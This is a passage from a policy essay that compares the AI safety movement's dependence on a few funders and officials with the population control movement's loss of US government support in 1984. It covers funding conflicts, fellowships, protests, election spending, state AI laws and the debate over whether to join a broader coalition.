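Funders can also influence what people say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements that it called "objectionable". The company that runs the fund's grant process says it does not want to recommend money for work likely to inflame public debate about AI. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is weak evidence of Coefficient's motives, since she was denied the money. But a group that wants to stop AI development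 has few other places to apply. The most promising is probably Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

Many of the donors who could reduce the movement's dependence on Coefficient got rich from AI companies. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate most of what they own. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that the seven pledges were worth $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. Coefficient had given away $7 billion by September, less than a fifth of that amount, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Nobody can force the founders to pay, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented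 the pledge as a response to inequality. Still, a tenth of the money, given to AI safety over ten years, would come to about $380 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient gave in 2025.

Such donors have a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy. The policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and Karnofsky has written that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kind of nonprofit that might do these reviews. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety and several other organizations have no published policy on donations from the companies' employees.

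Some funders have tried to avoid the problem. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient, which also invests in some AI companies, announced in October 2026 that by default it would donate its shares to a malaria charity, so that it would have no financial stake in the policies it pays people to promote. But Coefficient cannot protect its grantees from a fall in AI share prices, which would shrink the fortunes of many new donors at once, as the recession of the 1970s shrank the Ford Foundation's assets.

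Coefficient, the movement's largest funder, is also the primary funder of Transformer, a publication that has reported on the movement's funders. Transformer disclosed the funding in its article about Anthropic's donors.

### People inside government

Several fellowship programs train technical specialists and place them in government offices. More than 80 Horizon Institute for Public Service fellows have taken full-time posts in Congress, federal agencies, the White House and think tanks since 2022, according to the institute's job notice *Senior Program Associate* (2026). The institute planned to place 35 more in 2026, its largest group so far. Over the summer it was recruiting for 2027 through notices such as Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A similar program, TechCongress, placed 15 technologists in House and Senate offices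 in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving* (2026).

These numbers overstate the movement's presence in government. Some Horizon fellows went to think tanks or work on biotechnology, and the TechCongress fellows also cover subjects such as data privacy and energy. Fellows work for the office that hosts them, and many may not think of themselves as advocates. A senator can ignore a fellow's advice or decline to host another fellow. Unlike Reimert Ravenholt at USAID, fellows also don't have budgets to spend.

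A fellowship may matter more once the fellow has a senior job, as Mercedes Concepcion's did in the Philippines. AI fellowships are too recent to have produced a comparable case.

### Expert standing

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the field as led by elites. They contrast it with campaigns on climate change and animal welfare, whose organizers presented their causes early on as social problems. AI safety began as a technical problem that interested a small group of researchers, writers and donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to work on the risk of human extinction from AI. He introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

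Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator, thinks the AI safety movement's two strongest assets are expert credibility and vague public support for regulation. He told Transformer for *The AI safety movement needs normies* that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and he worries that a badly run popular campaign could damage both assets.

Officials also judge experts by their associations. Many people in AI safety have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that Coefficient's chief executive said "definitely has a lot of baggage", The Next Web reported. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", while Silicon Valley sees them as close to the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. Officials can therefore ignore a researcher with an excellent publication record because of who funded the research.

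Some people in AI safety have criticized the field's narrowness. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each whether the field had made any big mistakes. Nine said it had relied too much on abstract theory, and eight said it was too insular, for example because it had dismissed researchers who study bias and other present harms. Four thought people in the field deferred too much to a few leading thinkers. Three thought the field had underestimated the value of public support and legislation.

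The experts also criticized the field's closeness to AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were founded partly out of concern about safety, and five respondents thought it was probably bad that these companies exist, because they compete to build the systems that the field fears. Daniel Filan, one of the five, compared the situation to people who worry about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said that the field raises so much money and seeks so much influence that outsiders cannot easily tell its stated motives from a desire for power.

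McLean warns against treating these counts as a poll. He chose people partly for their variety of opinion and partly because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI took part, although several respondents criticized it. Everyone he interviewed already took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. A respondent who didn't mention public outreach may not have thought of it. The interviews are better evidence that senior people recognized the problem than of how many did. They also took place before most of the events that have tested the field's access to elites.

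### Members and protests

In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly white men, many with signs that only insiders would understand. The main demand was cautious, asking chief executives to promise to pause development if all the others did. A member of Congress would have little reason to fear a crowd of that size, especially in a city with a long history of protest.

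Far more people are worried about AI. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict the building of data centers, which run AI systems. But a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Polls also suggest that AI is not yet high among the issues that decide people's votes (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

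The campaigns against data centers are closer to an organized constituency than anything AI safety groups have built. People joined them out of concern for their electricity bills and the places where they live. An AI company could satisfy them by building elsewhere and still release a model that nobody outside the company had tested. The campaigners' votes help AI safety advocates only if the two groups agree on what to ask for.

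### Access since January 2025

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a public issue, President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Both countries then set up AI safety institutes to test new models.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for testing.

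A good part of the research continued under the new names. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project's backers include private donors as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The American center works with a program, run by two federal research agencies, that pays universities to study how AI models work inside and how to control them. Officials had changed the label and some of the purpose, much as USAID did in the 1980s.

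Advocates had more success in the states. In September 2025, California enacted Wiener's law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with a similar law by Alex Bores, then a state legislator, which takes effect in January 2027. Colorado had passed a law in 2024, mainly to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Industry groups wanted Congress to override laws like these, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation. The ban's opponents included governors of both parties and children's safety groups, so AI safety advocates can claim only part of the credit. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

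When the White House began to take more interest in the risks of AI in 2026, it turned to the companies. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement on what he called "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board as its three main promises. The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton came from outside the AI safety field, having made his career in securities law and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

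The table shows the access that independent advocates and AI companies had in mid-November 2026 to the kinds of arenas where the population control movement lost some access and kept some in 1984. It lists the two groups separately because they often want different things.

| Arena | Independent advocates | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Lost Biden's order; no part in signing the September accord | Signed the accord with the president |
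| Congress | New allies from January 2027, but too few votes to pass a law alone | Friends in both parties, and the easier task of blocking bills |
| Agencies | Fellows in some offices; safety research continues under other names | The renamed institute as their main point of contact |
| States | Laws in California, Colorado and New York | A president willing to challenge those laws |
| Foreign governments | Donors who pay for work in Europe and Asia; British research on alignment | A share in funding the same British research |
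| Companies | Influence through testing, publicity and sympathetic employees | Control over what they build and release |
| Public opinion | Wide agreement that AI is dangerous, but little attention to extinction | Wide distrust |

### What the industry's money bought

The companies tried to influence Congress mainly by funding campaigns. Leading the Future, a political funding network that favors lighter regulation, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its donors included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it supported won.

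These results don't show that Leading the Future was more effective. It supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it, and some of them had no record on AI. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favor of state regulation anyway. Its best-known success was the defeat of Bores in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million for him.

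After that primary, some of the network's donors pulled back. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. According to an Intercept analysis summarized by HR NEWS, the two main AI networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's Republican arm and another committee together spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere used voters' unease about data centers against Republican incumbents.

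Many Democrats now promise to investigate technology companies. A hearing or a subpoena needs only a majority in one chamber, but a federal law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, made the same point after the election when he urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. The industry can stop a bill in either chamber or at the White House.

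### How advocates have adapted

Advocates now talk more about security. Coefficient paired "AI safety" with "security" in the title of its 2025 appeal for more donors, and it lists security beside technical safety among the work it funds. Public First supported Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. This language suits officials who already worry about weapons and hackers, but it is less suited to other dangers. A system that deceives its developers during testing is not obviously a matter for security officials, and advocates who speak only of security may find it harder to raise that danger later.

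AI safety advocates have also spread their political work beyond the White House. State laws gave them something to defend when the White House had stopped listening, and two legislators who worked on such laws are now going to Washington. Public First worked with both parties, but UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, reports that several of the Republicans it backed lost and that it had more success with Democrats. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost. If most politicians who support AI regulation turn out to be Democrats, advocates could face the same problem as family planners, whose access changed with the president's party.

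MIRI has changed its approach more than most. Its leaders spent decades treating mass persuasion as a distraction, but in 2026 its president, Nate Soares, was touring to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. In February the two met Senator Bernie Sanders, and in March Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest. The Frame Fellowship trains YouTube, TikTok and Instagram creators to explain AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also pays creators, and now gives priority to job replacement as well as loss of control.

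Public campaigns are harder to control than private meetings. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement, and parted with him about two weeks later after listeners found a podcast in which he had said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man for throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had written about extinction from AI and posted on PauseAI's discussion server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but such incidents make officials more cautious about whom they meet. Advocates disagree about whether to make the movement broader or more careful.

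### Whose access grew in 2026

Executives can get a president's attention because they can offer things he wants, such as investment, new technology or a public promise. Independent advocates have only arguments and, through political committees, some money and volunteers. In 2026 the companies' access to the White House grew much more than the advocates'. Six companies negotiated promises directly with the president, who left them to carry out the promises themselves. Some of the promises, such as the outside auditor, resemble what advocates had been asking for, but advocates have no power to enforce them.

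Independent advocates gained most in Congress. From January 2027 they will have Wiener, Rutinel and other sympathetic members to call, and those members have a reason to listen because voters are hostile to AI. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. That access would be sturdier than a friendship with one official because it would survive the official's departure. But it depends on voters who mostly care about data centers, jobs and their children, and on Public First, which would lose its largest known donor if Anthropic decided that regulation no longer served the company's interests.

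The companies' own employees may turn out to be the advocates' most useful allies. In July 2026 they published a letter on pacing (how fast companies should develop more powerful systems), and OpenAI employees had already made it too embarrassing to complete a $25 million political donation. They are a small, well-paid group, and each company chooses whom to hire. But they can create problems for an executive directly, which a foundation or a fellow in a Senate office cannot do.

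## Whether the precedent holds for AI safety

The argument from 1984 is that a movement can lose the officials and donors it relies on whether or not its warnings are correct. People who compare AI safety advocates with the population controllers usually make a different point, that both predicted a disaster that was never going to happen.

### The comparison with Ehrlich

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Paul Ehrlich's prediction that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" with Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning in *Time* that a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone. The essay argues that evolution inclined people to expect doom. It also rejects Yudkowsky's analogy between fighting such a system and playing chess against a computer, because a computer can practice chess against itself millions of times but can't rehearse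 the real world that way. It blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, but this overstates his influence, since India had been running its own population program since 1951.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, makes a broader version of the comparison in the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He lists the population bomb with peak oil and other failed alarms, and calls the claim that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact".

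A list of failed predictions can't show how often such warnings fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true. Lewis accepts that nuclear weapons could have killed hundreds of millions of people. Another of his examples is a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. He puts Covid-19 deaths at 7 million, so the estimate was too high, but a government that had prepared for a pandemic because of the warning would have been glad it did.

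The comparison raises the question of what would count as being wrong. Ehrlich never changed his mind. The Breakthrough Institute notes that he co-wrote a paper, published the week he died, arguing that the Earth can sustain only 2.5 billion people. According to Pessimists Archive, Yudkowsky said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Most of those children will reach kindergarten in 2027 or 2028. Their survival will be consistent with "a fair chance", but many people will remember the remark as a failed prediction. Advocates who think the odds are much better have a reason to say so now, which most demographers who doubted Ehrlich did not do in time.

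Whether a warning is true and whether officials listen to it are separate matters. In the 1960s the population controllers persuaded Congress with an economic claim that later research could not confirm. The White House kept its position after a National Academy of Sciences panel backed a weaker version of that claim in 1986. No new evidence against family planning came before the United States cancelled its program in 2025. AI safety advocates could likewise lose all their access to officials despite being right about the danger, or keep it for decades with a claim that turns out to be false.

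Showing that Yudkowsky is nothing like Ehrlich would do little to protect the AI safety movement's access to elites. Even if the movement does depend on one rich couple, that would not make AI any safer. But the accuracy of forecasts and access to elites are connected, because Ehrlich's failed forecasts made it easier for opponents to dismiss the whole subject of population.

No published version of the argument about access seems to exist. The four-premise version tested here combines historians' findings about the population control movement with recent reporting on AI safety.

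### How dependent the population movement was

The claim that the population control movement depended on elites is easy to support for its early years, when a few foundations paid for the experts and a few members of Congress set aside the money. But by 1984, most members of the United Nations promoted family planning, clinics served millions of people, and the movement had more donors. Stevenson and Kähler name a dozen large private donors, from Milbank and Mellon to Buffett and Gates, and American donors of this kind were still giving about $150 million a year in the early 2000s.

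Having more rich donors makes a movement less dependent on any one of them, but it still depends on patrons. When a few officials stopped supporting the population control movement in 1984, it lost its influence over what the United States told other countries about population and which organizations got American money, but most of the money continued. When a few officials withdrew support again in 2025, nearly all the American money stopped. Other governments kept paying, though several paid less.

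The population movement depended on elites for its influence in Washington and, by 2025, for its American money, but it did not depend on Washington for everything. The precedent therefore supports only a limited conclusion about AI safety, because losing one government's support is a smaller loss than losing elite access altogether.

### What dependence can explain

Sharpless's account of American population policy poses a difficulty for the claim that dependence caused the loss. He points to old ideologies about population, Cold War assumptions about poor countries, the domestic quarrel over feminism, birth control and abortion, and growing concern about the environment, but does not list the movement's lack of members as a factor.

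Abortion, coercion and doubtful economics are also each closely tied to a particular loss. IPPF lost its grant because of the rule on abortion, UNFPA lost its contribution because of China's program, and the weak economic case helped the White House to call population growth neutral. The White House statement doesn't show whether coercion or abortion mattered more, since the Reagan Library's copy rejects coercion in one sentence and abortion in the next.

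But these causes explain only why the administration wanted to break with the movement, not why the break did it so little harm. In the argument over the draft in June 1984, USAID, the State Department and two former senators defended the old policy, while the other side could point to delegates at the coming Republican convention. Dependence helps explain that imbalance, even if abortion was the reason for the attack. To judge how much dependence mattered, we would need to know what would have happened without each of the causes.

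### The same movement without the abortion issue

If Americans of both parties had agreed about abortion and everything else had stayed the same, IPPF would have kept its grant, because the rule it refused to accept would not have existed. UNFPA would probably have kept its American contribution too. China was forcing sterilizations as well as abortions, but India's forced sterilizations in the 1970s had not stopped American support for family planning abroad from growing.

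The White House might still have called population growth neutral, since free-market economists were making that case and it suited the administration. The program's budget would also have been under pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Most See Rising Population Danger* (1988) reports that early in Reagan's term the budget office cut President Carter's $346 million request for fiscal 1982 by nearly a third. That was more than two years before the abortion rule, though the reduced figure still exceeded the program's existing budget.

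Later surveys help estimate how much abortion mattered to voters. *Do Public Attitudes Toward Abortion Influence Attitudes Toward Family Planning?* (2000), by the policy research organization RAND, describes a national survey of 1,500 Americans. Eighty percent supported American money for voluntary family planning abroad. Respondents were split on paying for abortion abroad, with 50 percent in favor and 46 percent against, but more than two-thirds of the opponents still supported the family planning aid.

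People opposed the aid mainly because they disliked foreign spending. Two-thirds of those who supported it also favored economic aid to other countries, compared with one-third of those who opposed it. Without the abortion issue, the program would have faced roughly the same risks as the rest of the foreign aid budget.

RAND's *Opinions That Count* (2000) drew on interviews with the legislative directors of members of Congress who did not vote consistently on population. These members made up about a tenth of Congress and were likely to decide close votes. Many of those who tended to oppose population aid volunteered that they feared the money would pay for abortions. They also believed that their constituents linked the two subjects, though most constituents did not.

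The RAND work is limited evidence about 1984. The interviews took place in 1997, after years of fighting over the abortion rule. The Hewlett, Packard and Rockefeller foundations, all major funders of the population field, sponsored the project. Forty-six percent of respondents said that family planning included abortion, but the interviewers then defined it as excluding abortion before asking about the aid, a definition that voters did not get from the program's opponents.

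Even so, the interviews and the sequence of events both indicate that abortion accounts for most of what happened. Without it, the movement would still have lost a president's endorsement of its economics and perhaps some money. But its two largest international organizations would probably have remained grantees, and its rules would probably not have changed with each new party in the White House. Dependence has to account for the losses that abortion does not explain.

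### The same movement with millions of members

Suppose abortion had been just as divisive, but the population control movement had had millions of organized American members, some of them active in Republican primaries. White House aides in June 1984 would then have had to worry about angry delegates on both sides. Reagan's officials might have kept the abortion rule out of the policy or delayed it until after the election. This is plausible, but nobody can test it because the movement never had such members.

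The closest thing to a test is Title X, the domestic family planning program that Congress created in 1970, because the people it serves can vote. When the first Bush administration barred Title X clinics from abortion counseling, a Senate attempt to uphold the ban failed 64 to 35, according to PAI. But the Supreme Court had already upheld the ban 5 to 4, and Bush vetoed the bill that would have blocked it. In 2025 the Trump administration froze some of Title X's money. The Population Reference Bureau's *Federal Overview FactSheet* (2025) estimated that a permanent freeze could leave 834,000 people without care within a year and end all Title X services in seven states.

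Having patients who could vote did not protect Title X from a determined president. But those patients were not an organized constituency, and many would not have known which program paid for their care. Title X is therefore a weak test of what millions of members would have done.

The anti-abortion movement is better evidence of what members can achieve. It had voters who cared about abortion above other issues, and it won a party platform, several laws and a rule that every Republican president since Reagan has applied. Every Democratic president since 1993 has rescinded that rule, so organized members secured the loyalty of one party without making the policy permanent.

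A mass membership might also have had other goals. Zero Population Growth, through which the population movement did attract members, had a president who was willing to consider compulsory sterilization. With millions of such members, the movement could have been more feared in 1984 but also easier to attack over coercion. On balance, members would probably have helped to protect the aid, but the evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence about abortion.

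### Why approval did not protect the aid

In May 1988 the Harris polling firm interviewed 1,250 adults for the Population Crisis Committee and Planned Parenthood, both of which opposed the abortion rule. Sixty percent wanted the United States to pay for family planning in developing countries even where abortion was legal. Harris's president told the Los Angeles Times that voters of both parties were sending candidates a signal. George H. W. Bush won that November and kept the rule.

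Politicians lose little by ignoring support of this kind. In a district of 1,000 voters with the proportions RAND found, 800 would favor the aid and 140 would want no money spent on family planning or abortion abroad. If the issue decided the votes of 5 of the 800 and 40 of the 140, a member of Congress who supported the aid would lose 35 votes on balance. The 5 and the 40 are invented, but the example shows how a legislator who reads the polls correctly can still side with a small minority.

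The approval was also less firm than it looked. Brown, in *Americans' Opinions on Population Issues Are Strong*, reports that in a national survey, apparently the same one that RAND used, four-fifths supported the aid and about half favored the limits that Congress had put on it. Voters could therefore support the program and still agree with its opponents about the limits. The share of Americans who called population growth a major problem also fell from 29 percent in 1992 to 18 percent in 1999, according to Gallup polls reported in *Public Opinion on Population Issues*, an encyclopedia article.

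Opinion can also follow policy. *Changes in American Opinion about Family Planning* (2004) found that support for the aid fell from 80 percent in 1998 to 69 percent in 2003. George W. Bush restored the abortion rule between the two surveys. The researchers suggest that his policy may have shaped opinion, though two surveys can't establish that.

The pattern has lasted. *Solid majority of US voters want reinstatement of international family planning funding* (Nater, 2025) reported in April 2025 that voters favored restoring the blocked money by 58 percent to 33. *New National Poll Finds Americans Strongly Support Global Reproductive Health* (PAI, 2026) found that 70 percent of registered voters wanted to maintain or increase the spending. Advocacy groups paid for both polls. In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill for the next fiscal year that would cap the program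 at $461 million, bar money for UNFPA and write the enlarged abortion rule into law (*Inappropriate Appropriations and Pronatalist Propaganda*, Dixon and Pachman, 2026).

AI safety also polls well, but there are signs that its support is similarly soft. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes an experiment that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data center in Pennsylvania, and the project did not go ahead. Signing takes much less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that, at last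 count, a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington against superintelligent AI, which is also few for a national demonstration.

Public approval can still matter when someone conveys it to politicians convincingly. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws because senators had become convinced of real grassroots opposition after hearing about it from figures such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn. On this account, the polls helped because trusted allies on the right were repeating what the public felt. That vote also blocked a proposal, whereas advocates who want a new law have to keep the public's attention through committees, amendments and a president's signature.

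### How closely AI safety advocates resemble them

AI safety advocates also depend on a few people, and one couple's foundation supplied most of their money in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game" and describes its successes as fragile. Trump revoked Biden's AI testing order in 2025, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay the AI law it had passed in 2024.

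AI safety advocates have broadened their base since then, with laws in three states, allies in the new Congress and a well-funded political committee. But the population controllers had a much broader base by 1984, and they still lost the White House's support. They also had a funded program established by law, which their opponents needed votes to shrink. AI safety advocates are worse placed in this respect because they mostly want laws that don't yet exist, and their opponents can win by doing nothing.

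The two movements are less alike in why their patrons might leave. Many new donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies and might leave if stricter rules threatened their wealth. The Ford Foundation had no such financial stake in birth rates.

The AI safety movement's loss of access in January 2025 also looks more like the changes after 1993 than like 1984. Trump revoked the testing order on his first day, much as new presidents have restored or lifted the abortion rule. The movement still had its main donors and experts, and it lost access because the other party had won.

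### Differences that might break the inference

The opponents of AI safety are mostly companies and investors, whereas the population movement's most effective opponents were religious voters. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI activism*, a study of historical protest movements, warns that it is easy to learn the wrong lessons from campaigns whose opponents could not spend billions of dollars on lobbying. An industry can outspend advocates, but it has few votes, and some of its donors withdrew in 2026 when their political spending became embarrassing. Companies can also compromise, and may accept outside auditors if their rivals must have them too, whereas anti-abortion voters will not settle for halving the number of abortions.

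AI companies are harder to outlast than the anti-abortion movement, though. Whenever a Democrat won the White House, the anti-abortion movement lost its influence there, and family planners regained their access within days. AI companies have allies in both parties and will still be there after the next election. An AI safety movement that loses to them might lose less access at first but take longer to regain it.

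AI safety also has advocates inside the companies it wants to regulate. Transformer credits them with getting companies to devote substantial computing power to research on making AI systems do what people intend. The population movement had loyal officials at USAID, who continued funding after 1984, but it had nobody inside the anti-abortion organizations. An election can't remove a company's safety researchers, but their employer can. Critics also worry that the companies use their work as "safetywashing", a display of concern that lets development continue at full speed. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, points out that the climate movement learned not to trust industry after companies such as Exxon lied about fossil fuels.

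Incidents might give the AI safety movement access to government that elections cannot. High birth rates produced no event that forced a president to act, and even the African famines of the 1980s had causes other than population. An AI system can fail in a single day and harm people who know which company made it. Such a failure could help advocates gain access even to a government that dislikes regulation. The White House did take more interest in AI risks in 2026, but it invited in the companies and not the independent advocates. Incidents involving activists can also hurt the movement. Late in 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat reportedly made by a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. The group condemned violence.

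Claims about AI can also be tested much faster than claims about the economics of population. Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover published their projections for India in 1958, and economists took until the 1980s to reach a rough judgment. Researchers can test each new AI model for dangerous abilities within weeks. This should help advocates if their warnings are sound, and it gives them a chance to correct themselves if not. But these tests don't settle the claim about extinction. Leicht notes that road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands, while no one can see the risk of extinction rise or fall. The public may see each new model released without a catastrophe as another failed prediction, like the famines that didn't happen.

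The last difference is speed. Thirty-two years passed between the founding of the Population Council and the population movement's loss in 1984, while Biden's testing order lasted only fifteen months. After 1984, IPPF needed about five years to recover its income, and UNFPA did not receive American money again until 1993. If the most dangerous systems arrive within a few years, a delay that long could last through the whole period in which regulation would help. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, but Transformer points out that the campaign needed twenty years after its first committee to win a ban on the slave trade, and about thirty more to win full abolition.

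None of these differences makes a loss of government access unlikely. Such a loss would be more damaging for AI safety because the industry has a presence in both parties and little time is available. But AI safety also has some protection that the population controllers lacked, because it has advocates inside companies and evidence arrives faster. The precedent still supports the modest claim that advocates who rely on a few officials should expect to lose them at some elections.

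### The dispute over a broad coalition

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to respond by joining a larger movement. Alex McCoy, who heads the left coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks they have to. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI in some way and that the organized constituencies that turn up will decide how. He thinks advocates can never match the industry's money by persuasion alone. He expects crowds to protest over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, and he sees these issues as symptoms of a few executives holding too much unaccountable power.

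John Sherman, who worries mainly about extinction, argues for the same approach as a way of reaching people. He wants advocates to seek out people who are concerned about their children or about data centers, and to take "side roads" from there to the larger risk. Transformer illustrates such concerns with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a company is building a data center behind the school, a teenager spends hours with a chatbot, and an older child wants to leave college for a construction job. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports Sherman, arguing that talk of existential risk will not build the civil society movement that regulation needs.

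Leicht thinks such a movement would stop caring about extinction. He argues that people join movements for specific demands and come to see a change in those demands as betrayal, but useful AI policy keeps changing. If advocates had built a movement around a pause at the ability of GPT-4, a model from 2023, or around a fixed limit on the computation used in training, its demands would already be unworkable. Related causes that attract sympathy, such as anger at technology companies, would be easier to explain and would take over.

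He also fears that if a rich funder organizes a protest, politicians can dismiss ordinary voters who already feel the same way. He says that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes and discount advice that they can trace to its large funders. As an example of how allies might disagree, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, says that opponents of data centers often talk about water use, which he thinks many AI safety researchers see very differently.

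Leicht is less hostile to constituencies than his title suggests. He admires Encode, a youth group that combined its general aims with support for a law against sexual images of children. He would also like several narrow groups for workers, artists and others, which would help AI safety advocates in particular fights without joining their movement. He and McCoy both want organized voters who care about issues other than extinction, but they disagree about whether AI safety advocates should openly join them.

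The population movement's change of goal at Cairo supports McCoy and Sherman in some ways. The movement's old concern about population growth got into the final agreement through a coalition that mostly had other goals, at a time when the economic case for limiting growth had weakened. The women's organizations also gave the population controllers allies who could lobby their own governments.

The same history supports Leicht's fear. RAND's *Beyond the Numbers* (2000) describes how the field shifted its attention after Cairo from total population to the lives of individuals and families. A population controller from 1970 would have said that other people had captured the movement, and Steven Sinding came close to saying this in his later complaint about Cairo.

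Some feminists believe the population establishment captured them, so each side thinks it lost its purpose to the other. That sounds more like a compromise than a capture. The compromise worked as long as one service met both goals. A woman who visited a clinic got the contraceptive she wanted, and people who wanted fewer births could be pleased too.

AI safety advocates would need a remedy that serves them and their allies in the same way. A law requiring independent testing before release could do this if the tests covered harm to children as well as help with making biological weapons. A local ban on data centers would do it less well, because the company can build elsewhere. If a company then offered to block sexual conversations with minors in exchange for Congress dropping the weapons tests, parents' groups might accept, and the safety advocates would have few members to mobilize against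 the deal. Family planners had a similar experience in 2021, when Democrats gave up repealing the abortion rule to get things they wanted more.

This favors Leicht's caution, but 1984 shows a weakness in his approach. The White House changed the policy even though the population controllers had the expert credibility and public support he wants to protect.

### How well the case supports each lesson

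A single history can't show which of its features mattered. The population organizations that survived had both several funders and allies in several places, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. AI safety advocates are also interested in this case because the movement lost, and a search for warnings will miss elite-led movements that kept their access. Even within this history, reliance on patrons did not always end in defeat, since the women's health movement also relied on foundations and won at Cairo.

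| Proposed lesson | Support in the case | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find more funders | Strong for survival, weak for influence | Other governments' grants helped IPPF and UNFPA to recover | Foreign donors could not change American policy, and several cut their own grants in 2025 |
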